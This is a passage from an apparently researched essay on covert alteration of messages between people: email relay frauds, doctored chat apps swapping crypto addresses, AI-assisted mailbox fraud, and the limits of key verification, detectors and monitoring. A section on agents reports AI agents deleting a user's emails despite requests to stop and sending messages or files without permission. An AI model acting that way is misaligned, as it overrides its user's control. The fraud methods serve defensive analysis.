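A few months before the payment, the attacker noticed an email thread about the coming investment. Check Point couldn't establish how, but the attacker was presumably reading somebody's mailbox. The attack then had four steps:

1. The attacker registered two lookalike domains. One was the startup's domain with an extra "s" at the end, and the other closely resembled the investor's, again with an extra "s".
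2. From the false startup domain, the attacker wrote to the investor as the startup's chief executive. From the false investor domain, the attacker wrote to the startup as the manager handling the investment. Both emails had the subject line of the original thread.
3. Each company answered the address it saw, so its replies went to the attacker.
4. The attacker read each reply, decided whether to edit it and sent it on from the matching false domain.

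The attacker sent 18 emails to the Chinese side and 14 to the Israeli side. Some were edited real messages and others were invented, though Check Point doesn't say how many of each. Once both companies were replying to the false addresses, the attacker probably no longer needed access to anyone's mailbox, so changing a password by then would not have stopped the attack.

All 32 emails came from false addresses. If the readers had an independent 2% chance of noticing the extra "s" in each email, the attacker would have had a 52% chance of getting all 32 past them. At 5% per email, the attacker's chance would have fallen to 19%. But the chances weren't independent, because someone who has already answered an address has little reason to check it again. The attacker therefore probably ran the greatest risk with the first email to each side.

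The chief executive and the investor's manager arranged to meet in Shanghai, which would have given them a second channel besides email. Ben David thinks they would have discussed the changed bank details there and that the theft would then probably have failed. At the last moment, the attacker emailed both of them to cancel, giving each a different excuse.

An intermediary can make spot checks less frequent if people arrange them over the channel it controls. The earlier calculation didn't account for this, because it assumed that Ana and Ben decide how often they compare messages. The Shanghai meeting was vulnerable because both people accepted a cancellation by email. A phone call to rearrange it might have exposed the attacker, since the two excuses didn't match. Ana and Ben could protect a planned meeting by agreeing not to accept a cancellation by email alone.

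The investor's bank warned of a problem with a transfer, and a few days later the startup realised that its money hadn't arrived. The two sides then spoke by phone and quickly understood that somebody had stolen the 1 million dollars. They noticed only then that some of the emails had been altered, because neither company had a reason to compare copies before the money went missing.

Poor records then slowed the investigation. The startup's mail provider had kept records of only the last five logins, all by the startup's employee, so the investigators had little hope of telling when an intruder might have been in the account. They also had only phone screenshots of the suspicious emails, without the technical headers that show where a message came from. They collected the mailboxes of everyone copied into the original thread and searched them for words from the screenshots until they found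 the actual emails.

Check Point recommends keeping access logs for at least six months. These logs would help establish how an intruder got in, but they wouldn't record the editing, which the attacker could do on a private computer. In this case, the investigators reconstructed the relay from the emails and their headers.

After the theft, the attacker also tried to steal the next round of investment. Even after Check Point had dealt with the attack, the startup's finance chief kept receiving one email a month in which the attacker posed as the chief executive and asked for a transfer. Occasional checks deter an intermediary only if being caught has serious consequences, and this attacker doesn't seem to have worried about them.

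### Two months in a mailbox

Check Point investigated another relay that December. Ben David (2020), in *IR Case*, calls the attackers the Florentine Banker group. They targeted three British and Israeli finance firms and began by tricking one employee into giving up an email password.

The attackers then read the mail to learn who approved payments and how. They created rules that moved messages containing words such as "invoice", "returned" or "fail" into a folder the employee rarely opened. This let them hold back real messages while they wrote to the firm's contacts from lookalike domains. The diverted emails stayed in the employee's mailbox, so a careful search might have revealed the attack.

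In one deal, the firm suggested paying into a British account to save time, and the other party replied that it didn't have one. The attackers gave the firm a British account of their own instead. A program that only swaps account numbers couldn't have done this, because the genuine reply contained no number to replace. Someone had to understand from the conversation that the firm wanted a British account.

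The attackers also sent their own payment orders to the firm's contact at its bank, and corrected the details when the bank rejected the orders. They attempted four transfers totalling £1.1 million, of which the banks recovered £570,000. Check Point puts the loss at about £600,000, although subtracting the recovered money from the total gives £530,000.

Reliance on human labour limited this operation. In its two months inside the mailbox, the group worked Monday to Friday and altered only English conversations. It didn't use several Hebrew threads that contained valuable leads, so Check Point assumes its members couldn't read them. A language model could translate those threads and read them at any hour, so an attacker with the same access could now do more than this group did.

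### Apps that show each person a different address

An attacker who relays messages has to persuade both people to write to a false address, but an infected messaging app can alter messages even when they are writing to the right person and the conversation is end-to-end encrypted.

The doctored versions of WhatsApp and Telegram that ESET described in 2023 reached people through Google adverts. These led to YouTube channels, which linked to copies of the apps' official websites. ESET thinks the criminals mainly targeted Chinese speakers, because China blocks both apps and people there are used to getting them indirectly.

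On Android, a sender who restarted the infected Telegram app could see the swapped cryptocurrency address. But the infected Windows version ran the altering code again each time it started, so the sender always saw the original address and the recipient saw only the attacker's. ESET says victims of this version could not discover the tampering "without comparing chat histories".

They would have to compare the characters outside the app, for example by reading them out on a phone call. Opening the chat on another device to check the messages could give the attackers access to the account, because one of the Windows versions intercepted the login code that Telegram sends when somebody signs in on a new device.

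Doctor Web's *Nice chatting with you* (2025) gives more detail about the cheap Android phones sold with such software already installed. Most had names like those of well-known models, such as "S23 Ultra". Their stated Android version was 14, but they ran Android 12. A tool on them also falsified the technical details shown in popular testing apps, so a buyer who tried to check the phone could get false information.

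The infected WhatsApp replaced wallet addresses in messages the phone's owner sent and received. In both cases, the sender still saw the correct address, while the recipient saw the attackers'. So even if Ana was careful about her own phone, her messages could be altered if Ben's was infected. If he then sent her money that never arrived, each could show the other a chat that seemed to prove their side.

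The software recognised addresses by their form, for example 34 characters beginning with T for the cryptocurrency Tron. It also sent every WhatsApp message on the phone to the attackers' server, which gave them the kind of archive needed for subtler changes, though Doctor Web doesn't report any. Updating the app didn't help the victims, because the software replaced WhatsApp's update address with the attackers' own.

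One of the attackers' wallets had received more than 1 million dollars over two years, and another held half a million. About 20 more held up to 100,000 dollars each. Doctor Web couldn't calculate a total because the attackers' server could supply new wallet addresses at any time. From June 2024, customers installed Doctor Web's antivirus program on phones they had just bought, and its scan flagged the false WhatsApp. Victims apparently hadn't uncovered the scheme by reading their messages.

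### How the cases compare

| Case | Attacker's position | What changed | Who saw what | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup and investor | Relay through two lookalike domains | Emails, including bank details; some invented messages | Each side saw the attacker's version, while sent folders kept the originals | Unknown; the attacker spotted the deal a few months before the payment | Bank warning, missing money, then a phone call |
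| Florentine Banker | One mailbox, then lookalike domains | Bank details and payment instructions | Contacts saw false emails, and mailbox rules hid real ones from the employee | Two months inside the firm's systems | Fraudulent transfers |
| WhatsApp for Android, 2023 | Infected phone | Cryptocurrency addresses | Sender saw the original, recipient saw the attacker's | Unknown | ESET examined the app |
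| Telegram for Android, 2023 | Infected phone | Cryptocurrency addresses | Sender saw the original until a restart, recipient saw the attacker's | Unknown | ESET examined the app |
| Telegram for Windows, 2023 | Infected computer | Cryptocurrency addresses | Sender always saw the original, recipient saw the attacker's | Unknown | ESET examined the app |
| WhatsApp on new phones, 2025 | Phone infected before sale | Cryptocurrency addresses sent and received | Sender saw the original, recipient saw the attackers', whichever of them had the infected phone | At least from June 2024; one wallet took in money over two years | Antivirus scans |

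None of these accounts credits the discovery to someone who thought a message sounded wrong. The startup and its investor noticed odd emails only after they knew the money was gone.

### The cases nobody would find

These cases came to light because money went missing or because an analyst examined some software. If an intermediary adds "finally" to Ana's message, no money goes missing. The startup knew what payment to expect, but Ben has no similar measure of how much he should trust Ana. He may trust her less, but nobody will start an investigation because of a colleague's tone.

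The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often people alter messages for other purposes. Suppose criminals changed the tone of messages as often as they changed payment details, but half of the thefts were discovered and only one in 100 of the changes in tone. About 98% of the known cases would then be thefts. A short list of known cases would probably contain only thefts even if changes in tone were common.

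There is still good reason to think that people alter messages to steal more often than to cause bad feeling, because theft makes money. Those who want to cause bad feeling, such as a hostile state or a jealous former partner, would also be less likely to leave a financial trail. But this is an argument about motives, and the criminal cases can't confirm it.

The reports may also miss smaller changes within the cases they cover. Investigators looking for stolen money naturally concentrate on bank details. If the attacker also made the investor's emails friendlier to keep the startup from asking awkward questions, Check Point may not have thought this worth reporting.

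Examining a program works best when the changes it makes to text have a recognisable form. Some of the clippers contained patterns for finding wallet addresses and a list of replacements, so an analyst could tell what they were for. A program that reworded whole sentences would need neither, and might contain only a function that sends text to a server and displays the reply, roughly as a translation feature does.

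### Whether a language model has done it

A limited search of web and news reports up to December 2026 found no confirmed case in which a language model altered messages between two people, either for a criminal or on its own initiative. The search didn't cover AI companies' reports on misuse, incident databases or research papers, so a documented case may exist. The search did find cases in which AI systems helped criminals read mail, invent messages or impersonate people, and a few in which agents deleted or sent things without permission.

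The closest case is EvilTokens, a criminal service that opened in February 2026 and charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026), victims typed a code into Microsoft's real sign-in page and unknowingly gave the criminals access to their email. An AI chatbot then summarised and translated the emails, found discussions of payments and suggested whom to impersonate. It could also draft messages in the name of a trusted contact.

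Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, adds that the service used Llama models to score mailboxes by how much money they might yield and GPT-4o-mini to translate emails. It then proposed three frauds for each mailbox. The Florentine Banker group had spent up to two months reading emails for this purpose and couldn't use the threads in Hebrew. Microsoft's Steven Masada warned that criminals may now understand a stolen mailbox "in minutes".

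EvilTokens shows that criminals can already access private mail and use software to work out who trusts whom, and the full scenario requires both. Neither account describes the service rewording a real message on its way from one person to another. A customer with access to a mailbox could still have done this by copying an email into a chatbot and asking for a different version. In September 2026 Microsoft and its partners seized 50 of the service's websites, and London police arrested two men and later released them on bail while the investigation continued.

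Other frauds use invented conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes an email with a false invoice in the name of the software company ServiceNow. Below the invoice, the criminals had added a made-up "forwarded" exchange in which an executive of the target company and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The exchange lacked the header details that a real forwarded email has, and it included the suspicious remark that there was "no need to copy me".

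Mimecast's *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads* reports similar invented threads, in which a senior executive approves an urgent payment (BEC stands for business email compromise, or fraud through business email). Mimecast attributes the text to a language model partly because it is fluent, coherent and free of the usual grammatical mistakes. This is weak evidence, since many people also write fluent emails. The attached PDF files are a stronger sign of automation, because a program created them immediately before the emails were sent.

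An invented thread can look much like an altered one to the employee who has to pay, because both seem to show two people agreeing on something. Calling the executive would expose an invented thread, but it would expose an altered one only if the employee also checked the account number.

The largest recent case concerns impersonation. In November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men accused of stealing about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026) reports that they allegedly used AI to copy the voices, and sometimes the faces, of chief executives on calls to accounting staff. No court has yet convicted the men.

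The supposed chief executive then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer, played by another member of the group. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* explains that the group generally used the names of real lawyers at major firms, so an employee who looked up the name would find a real person. The employee seemed to get independent confirmation, but the group had allegedly staged this check by supplying the second channel too. The attacker in the Shanghai case had to cancel a similar check.

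At least one check that did not come from the group worked. An employee of a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, and the bank's back office stopped it before the money left.

### Agents acting without permission

In the known cases of AI agents acting without permission, the agents deleted or sent messages. In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent began deleting her email and kept going despite her repeated requests to stop. She said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*).

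In August 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* reported on an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing. The following month, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had found FBI addresses in their Gmail account and emailed the bureau without asking. Hindustan Times said in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* that it couldn't verify the claim, and the original post has disappeared.

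All of these actions are easier to notice than a changed word. A deleted email leaves a gap, and a sent one normally leaves a copy in the sent folder. If Ana asked an agent to forward Carla's message to Ben and the agent shortened it, Ben would have no reason to report anything. Even if he found out, he would probably call it a poor summary. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that rewording doesn't happen than it would be for deletion.

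### Proving that a model was involved

Even when investigators find an altered message, they may not be able to tell whether a person or a model changed it. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's work for more than 625,000 organisations, calls proving AI use in an attack "operationally difficult". In many incidents, the data that security software collects shows no sign of AI use. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its explanation of why proof is hard seems sound.

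The exception it gives is an attacker who used about a dozen AI agents to develop and test malicious software. Sophos could show this because the attacker had left the whole system, including its notes, on a device inside a customer's network. Sophos found no evidence that the finished software contained any AI, so investigators who had seen only that software might never have learned how the attacker made it.

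Altered email would usually leave investigators even less evidence. If the thief in the startup case had pasted each email into a language model, Check Point would have found the same domains, headers and altered text, because the editing would have happened on a computer it never examined.

Sophos describes LameHug, a malicious program that asked a language model on an outside server to write commands for each computer it infected. The traffic to the AI service was one of the few reliable ways to detect it. An app that rewrote messages could avoid that traffic by sending the messages to the attackers' own server, as the infected phones already did, and running the model there.

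The company that provides a model may have better evidence than the victims, since its records could show someone repeatedly submitting other people's emails and asking for small changes. AI companies' misuse reports are therefore a likely place for the first confirmed case to appear. An attacker who runs an openly available model on private hardware leaves no such records.

The empty search result is therefore only weak evidence that no such cases have happened. Suppose there had been ten, each with a one in ten chance of being discovered, and that investigators could prove the model's role in one in ten of those discovered. There would still be about a 90% chance of no confirmed case. These rates are guesses, but they would have to be much higher for the lack of confirmed cases to be strong evidence.

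## How well users and platforms check messages in practice

People seldom check whether a message was altered. In a messaging app, two people can compare codes based on their encryption keys. Researchers call this comparison an authentication ceremony. *Sounds Good?* (2024) reports that people almost never perform the ceremony, and that most don't know that skipping it gives them less security than they expect.

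### A staged attack on Signal

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues simulated an attack on 28 computer science students in Vienna. Each student used Signal to chat with "Bob", a member of the research team in another room. Partway through, the researchers placed an intermediary between them. Signal stopped delivering messages and displayed an error about Bob's new key. The instructions then asked the students to verify Bob's identity and told them they could call him into the room.

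Seven of the 28 students compared the keys correctly, and eight never found the page that displays them. The other thirteen wrongly believed they had verified Bob. Six of these thought that accepting his new key was the verification, and four had met him or asked him questions. One asked Bob whether he thought the chat was secure. Talking to Bob doesn't expose a relay, because the real Bob is at the other end.

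The app reported a mismatch to the seven who compared keys. Three suspected some kind of attack, but three others thought the app was broken. One student said, "Well great, and now what?" So people may not reach the right conclusion even when a check works.

These screens gave no instructions in 2016, and Signal has since redesigned them. But the students had advantages that Ana and Ben lack. The error blocked their chat, and they had been told to verify Bob. If an intermediary is present from the first message, Ana and Ben get no warning.

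### Friends who knew what to compare

In *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues recruited pairs of friends, mostly students. One friend had to get a credit card number from the other over WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn, after making sure that the friend was at the other end and that nobody else could read the messages. Twelve pairs received only this task. Another 24 also read a few slides explaining that a hacker could intercept their messages and that both friends should see the same key.

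The slides raised the overall success rate from 14% to 79%. With the slides, the rate was 96% for Viber, 79% for WhatsApp and 63% for Messenger. Even people who had just read that the ceremony existed took an average of 11 minutes to find and complete it.

These rates are generous, because the researchers counted a comparison as a success even if the friends sent the key through the app they were checking. Seven pairs texted the key in WhatsApp, and ten did in Messenger. An intermediary could replace the key in such a message. In WhatsApp, at most 13 of the 24 pairs used a method the researchers considered secure, and in Messenger at most eight did. Pairs did better in Viber because it displays the key only during a call that users make from the verification screen.

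Without the slides, most pairs relied on a familiar voice or face, or asked about something only the friend would know. None of these methods exposes a relay, but software can make shared knowledge more useful. Vaziripour and colleagues cite an experiment with the app ChatSecure in which 85% of 20 participants succeeded when using a shared secret, compared with 30% when scanning a code and 20% when comparing keys.

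ChatSecure used a method in which two people check their keys by typing an answer they both know, such as what Ana and Ben ate at Carla's leaving party. Each app combines the answer with the keys it has, and the two apps check for a match without revealing the answer. If an intermediary has given Ana and Ben different keys, the check fails even though both answers are right. The intermediary could pass only if it knew the answer, so Ana and Ben should choose something that isn't in their mail.

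### Sixty digits

Signal and WhatsApp display a 60-digit code in 12 groups of five. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) asked 162 people whether pairs of codes matched. Some pairs differed in only one group, just after the middle, where people tend to look least carefully. Participants accepted 43.5% of these near matches when the codes had 60 digits and 13.2% when they had 20. At 60 digits, 31% of participants accepted all four near matches they saw.

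Few attackers could produce a key whose full-length code nearly matches the real one. They would have to generate keys until one happened to give almost the right digits, which Turner and colleagues estimate would take about 2⁹⁵ hash computations. A machine that did a trillion per second would need more than a billion years. Shortening the code to 20 digits makes it easier to read but cuts the work to about 2²⁹ computations, which an ordinary computer could do quickly.

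Most intermediaries would produce a code that looks completely different. The study doesn't measure how many people miss a difference that large, because the researchers used pairs of completely different codes to test attention and excluded the 22 people who got one wrong. Those people were 12% of those who finished, though some may have been clicking through for the $2 payment.

Better design seems to help. Vaziripour and colleagues later modified Signal for *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, and Turner and colleagues report that rephrasing the task and redesigning the screens made the authentication ceremony easier to understand and perform.

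Another approach uses accounts that people already have. *SOAP* (2024) describes a protocol in which Ben proves that his key is his by showing that he controls a particular account, such as a social media account. Häring, Grohs and colleagues tested it in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* Participants played whistleblowers who had to verify journalists' identities under attack. The government in the scenario caught three of nine participants in the pilot and one of 18 after the researchers improved the interface. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. The method fails if the intermediary also controls the social media account.

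### Why people who could check don't

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why people skip the ceremony. Turner and colleagues cite Peter Gutmann, who asked two large organisations whether their staff ever checked the keys of the servers they logged into. The organisations had several thousand computer-literate users between them, but nobody could recall a single case.

For *Why I Can't Authenticate*, a security researcher kept a diary of such checks for five months. The obstacles included forgetfulness, mental effort and social awkwardness. In an article about the study, the research centre CISPA calls planning the biggest problem, since it involves arranging a meeting and knowing how to do the check. Ana might also hesitate to ask Ben for a check because asking could sound as if she suspected him.

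Email users check even less. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) measured how often people at a large university used S/MIME and PGP, two established systems for signing and encrypting email. Of 37,089 users, 5.46% had ever used either. Only 2.8% of their 81.6 million emails were signed, and 0.06% were encrypted.

The figure for signatures matters more here, because a signature can reveal a changed word. When so few people sign their mail, Ben has no reason to wonder why Ana's message is unsigned. An intermediary that alters the message can therefore remove her signature instead of forging one. To catch this, Ben's mail program would need to have a record that Ana always signs and warn him when a message from her arrives unsigned.

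In a study of one university, even users who had set up the software and exchanged the necessary certificates encrypted only 3.36% of their emails to each other on average. An employer that signs all staff mail automatically would have a much higher rate of signatures.

### Codes read aloud

Ana and Ben can compare keys without meeting. Some encrypted calling apps display a short code, often two words, for the callers to read to each other. A two-word code has 65,536 possible values, so an intermediary should have a 0.0015% chance of producing a match.

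Shirvanian and Saxena (2015), in *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, found that people fall far short of this level of security. In their study, 128 people placed calls over the internet and listened to a speaker for a minute. The participants then judged whether spoken codes matched the ones on the screen and came from the same speaker.

| What participants heard | Their error | Two words | Four words |
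|---|---|---|---|
| Right words, right voice | Rejected it | 22% | 25% |
| All words wrong, right voice | Accepted it | 26% | 32% |
| Right words, another person's voice | Accepted it | 40% | 38% |
| Right words, imitated voice | Accepted it | 44% | 39% |

Doubling the code from two words to four should have made it 65,536 times as strong, but people accepted wrong codes slightly more often. They accepted the code 52% of the time when only one of the four words was wrong, though an intermediary would rarely get the other three right by luck.

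The participants judged dozens of codes from people they didn't know, so boredom probably contributed to the errors. Ben should recognise Ana's voice more reliably than the voice of someone he has heard for a minute, but a code gives him little speech to judge by. Shirvanian and Saxena's *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (2014) cites an experiment in which listeners identified a speaker 31% of the time from the word "hello" and 66% of the time from a full sentence.

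False rejections also weaken the check. Suppose one call in 1,000 has an intermediary that changes both words. If Ben rejected a code, the error rates in the table imply that the chance of an intermediary would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%, so he would be right to assume that he had misheard.

Voice imitation has improved greatly since these studies. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about four out of five comparisons, and recognised only about three in five of the AI-generated voices as artificial. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people did significantly better than chance, though they could still have missed many fakes.

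Viber's 96% success rate is less reassuring than it seems, because its users compare keys over a call within the app. Lee's program for replacing account numbers in a live call could probably also replace a code used to compare keys. *VOICE-ZEUS* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2023) describes voice manipulations that target a similar check in Zoom's encrypted meetings.

As one remedy, SPIES Lab proposes having software transcribe the spoken code and compare it with the one on the screen. That would prevent many of the errors with wrong words, but Ben would still have to decide whether the voice was Ana's.

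### A public record of keys

If people won't compare keys, their phones can do part of the job. *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* proposes certificates for users' keys, so that Ana could learn Ben's key without trusting the messaging company. Large messaging companies have instead adopted key transparency. The company keeps a public record of which key belongs to which account, and can add to the record but not quietly rewrite it. The check works like this:

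1. When Ben sets up the app, the company adds his public key to the record, which is a Merkle tree.
2. When Ana's phone asks for Ben's key, the company sends it with a proof that the record contains it.
3. Ben's phone looks up his own entry and checks that it contains only keys he registered.
4. Outside auditors check that each new version of the record preserves the old entries. They also publish the hash at the top of the tree, which makes a split-view attack harder.

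If the company gives Ana an intermediary's key under Ben's name, that key must appear in the record for the proof to work, so Ben's phone can find it. The record replaces account names with scrambled labels so that outsiders can't use it as a phone directory.

WhatsApp introduced key transparency in 2023, and the internet company Cloudflare began auditing its record the following year. At launch, WhatsApp showed the result of the check when a user opened a contact's encryption screen, which many people never do. In December 2023, Apple added a version to iMessage that warns users about unexpected keys, but only if they have turned the feature on. Meta extended key transparency to Messenger in 2025, and the encrypted mail service Proton Mail also has a version.

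The warnings can be hard to interpret because a key also changes when Ben buys a new phone. Some of the Vienna students dismissed a real mismatch as a fault in the app. The record ties a key to an account, not to a person, so if an attacker opens an account in Ana's name, its key is genuine for that account.

Like any check of keys, key transparency also misses edits at the endpoint.

### Why AI-text detectors answer the wrong question

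A platform that can read messages could run the text itself through an AI-text detector, which estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text in tests. Newer detectors are much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on fully human and fully AI-written text, even on passages of under 50 words.

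Lightly edited text is harder to classify. In 2025, Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi found that detectors often flagged human writing that a model had only slightly polished, and had trouble telling light editing from heavy. Pangram's researchers then built EditLens, a detector that estimates how much a model has edited a text. It scored 90.4% at sorting human, AI-written and mixed texts, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. That is a good result, but it comes from the developers' own tests.

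Even with a perfect detector of AI-written text, Ben couldn't tell whether Ana approved the words. Suppose half of her messages pass through an AI assistant with her consent, and an intermediary that alters messages always uses AI to do it. A positive result would only double the odds of tampering, for example from one in a million to one in 500,000. The detector may also miss an intermediary that changes only an account number, since that doesn't require a language model.

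A single changed word is also too little text for a watermark to reveal. Some companies could watermark their models' output by steering the models towards certain words. In a simple version, software divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model always picks from one half. Ana's own words would fall in that half about 50% of the time by chance, so one matching word is very weak evidence that a model chose it. To reduce false alarms to one in a million, a detector would need about 20 words in a row that the model had chosen. The altered message to Ben has nine words, and the intermediary may have chosen only a few of them.

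### Looking for signs around the message

An intermediary may leave traces outside the text. Mail services look for anomalies such as a sign-in from an unusual country, a new rule that hides emails about invoices, or a sender's domain that differs by one letter from a familiar one. These checks would have had a reasonable chance of catching the lookalike domains in the startup case and the Florentine Banker group's mailbox rules. They would probably miss an edit by an assistant Ana had authorised, because its access is normal.

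Banks can catch altered payment details without seeing the message. Since 2020, British banks have compared the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account, and banks in the euro area have had to offer the same check since October 2025. A swapped account number would usually cause a mismatch, unless the thief had also given Ben a plausible reason to pay somebody else, but cryptocurrency addresses have no such check.

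An audit log records who opened, changed or deleted a stored message. In June 2023 the US State Department used one to discover that an unfamiliar program was reading its email. Microsoft attributed the intrusion to a Chinese hacking group. Many customers couldn't have discovered this themselves, because at the time Microsoft included that log only in its more expensive plans. It later made the log more widely available.

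That case involved reading mail, but a log can also record edits to Ana's sent folder. It won't show a change made before the server stored the message. If Ana's assistant edits a message using her permissions, the edit may look like hers in the log. Somebody who runs the server may also be able to delete the log, so keeping a copy elsewhere is useful.

App integrity checks test whether a program is the version its maker published. In 2022 Meta released Code Verify, a browser extension that compares the WhatsApp code a browser loads with a reference hash held by Cloudflare. Similar checks on phones could expose altered apps that swap payment addresses. But the cheap Android phones that Doctor Web examined also showed false technical details, and a device like that might falsify the result of a check. Integrity checks also wouldn't catch a genuine app that writes a misleading summary.

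A provenance label is a signed history attached to an image, video or sound file. If Ana's phone signed her voice message as she recorded it, Ben's phone could detect that somebody had later inserted a word. But many services strip these labels when they process a file, so a missing label is weak evidence of tampering. Ordinary text messages rarely have one.

### A billion messages

Large-scale monitoring runs into a base-rate problem. Suppose a platform carries a billion messages a day and intermediaries alter one in a million of them. A detector flags 99% of the altered messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These figures are illustrative, and this detector is far better than any existing detector of small wording changes.

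| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Unaltered | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| All messages | 1,000,989 | 998,999,011 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only 990 of about a million alerts are true, or roughly one in 1,000. At one minute per alert, the platform would need almost 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Most reviewers couldn't tell whether a message had been altered, because a message with "finally" in it looks normal to someone who hasn't seen Ana's original.

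Catching every altered message would add only ten true alerts. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged one message in a million, about half of its alerts would be true. Adding a second test with the same error rates would have about the same effect if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But two tests that both react to an unusual tone would often make the same mistake.

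The platform could also check only the messages that change a known supplier's bank details. Suppose there are a million of these, and 500 are fraudulent. The same detector would then produce about 495 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, and customers could reasonably ring the suppliers in all 1,500 cases. Monitoring is therefore far more promising for payments than for tone, because no similar category of messages contains most of the hostile adverbs.

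### The cost of reading messages to protect them

Email companies already scan mail for spam and malicious links, so also checking it for altered payment details may reduce users' privacy only slightly more. A platform that uses end-to-end encryption would have to inspect messages on people's phones, before encryption or after decryption.

Fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) against proposals to scan phones for illegal material. They warned that the scanning software could be abused and would create new weaknesses. In 2022, Apple abandoned its plan to scan photos for child abuse images. Using a scanner to detect altered messages would also put another program that could alter them on the user's device. A platform that altered messages itself would have no reason to report what its scanner found.

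Ana's and Ben's apps could instead compare hashes of each message automatically, without showing the platform either copy. The apps would need to compute each hash from the message and a secret stored only on the two phones. Otherwise the platform could hash likely sentences, such as "I can do Thursday", and see which one matched. Comparing hashes would avoid most of the false alarms in the base-rate example, but it would still miss an edit made before Ana's app computed its hash or after Ben's app did.

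| Check | Where it can expose an intermediary | What it misses | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing keys in person | Chat server that supplies false keys; relay through a false account | Writing and reading assistants, translation layers, infected devices | None from the platform |
| Reading a code aloud | The same positions, if the intermediary can't alter the call | The same edits at the endpoint, and a convincing voice clone | None from the platform |
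| Key transparency | Chat server that supplies false keys | Edits at the endpoint; false accounts with keys of their own | Small: a public record with scrambled account names |
| Personally signed email | Mail server that changes a signed message | Edits before signing or after verification; missing signatures that nobody questions | None from the platform |
| AI-text detector | None reliably | Small edits in any position, and any edit made without AI | High: the detector has to read the text |
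| Anomaly detection | Hijacked account; relay through lookalike addresses | Authorised assistants, translation layers, the platform itself | Moderate for sign-ins and addresses, high for wording |
| Bank's name check | Any position, if the edit changes a bank account number | Everything except bank payments | Small: the bank already handles the payment |
| Audit log | Hijacked account; edits to mail stored on a server | Edits on a device, summaries and translations | Moderate: a record of who opened what and when |
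| App integrity check | Infected device with a doctored app | Genuine apps that change the meaning; devices that falsify the result | Small: details of the device and its software |
| Provenance label | Server that edits a signed recording | Most text; edits before signing; files without labels | Moderate: the label may show when and how someone made the file |
| Automatic comparison of hashes | Mail or chat server | Edits before the first hash or after the second | Small, if the hashes include a secret |
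| Comparing the words over a second channel | Any position that doesn't also control that channel | A writing assistant's edit, if Ana has only her sent copy to check | None from the platform, but Ana and Ben have to reread their messages together |

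## What secret alteration and the suspicion of it do to trust

Ben can mistakenly believe a message from Ana that somebody has altered, or doubt one that she really wrote. The first mistake is easy to make because people rarely check whether their messages have been altered. The second can happen without an intermediary, since Ben only has to suspect that there is one.

How suspicious Ben should be of a message depends on what is at stake. Let h be the chance that somebody altered the message, B the harm of believing an altered message and D the harm of doubting a true one. Doubting does less harm on average than believing only if hB is greater than (1 − h)D, which means h is above D/(B + D). If a message gives new bank details for a payment of £100,000 and doubting it costs Ben a phone call worth £2, he should ring even if only one such message in 50,000 is false. If he dismisses a reproach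 that Ana meant, he may hurt her about as much as believing a false one would hurt him. B and D would then be about equal, so he should doubt the reproach only if it is more likely than not that somebody altered it.

Most research on these mistakes concerns AI that the sender chose to use, or that readers thought the sender had used. If Ben found out that Ana had a chatbot write to him, he would learn something about her. He could react quite differently to finding out that an intruder had changed her message, because he would learn nothing about her from that.

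### Readers who suspect nothing

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four, and the researchers lightly edited them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

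| What readers heard about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who heard nothing judged Alex just as kindly as those who believed Alex had written every word. The third row gives a rough measure of suspicion. If the readers in that row averaged the human and AI impressions, weighted by the chance p they gave to a chatbot having written the email, then 0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94), so p is about 19%. The same calculation gives roughly zero for readers who heard nothing.

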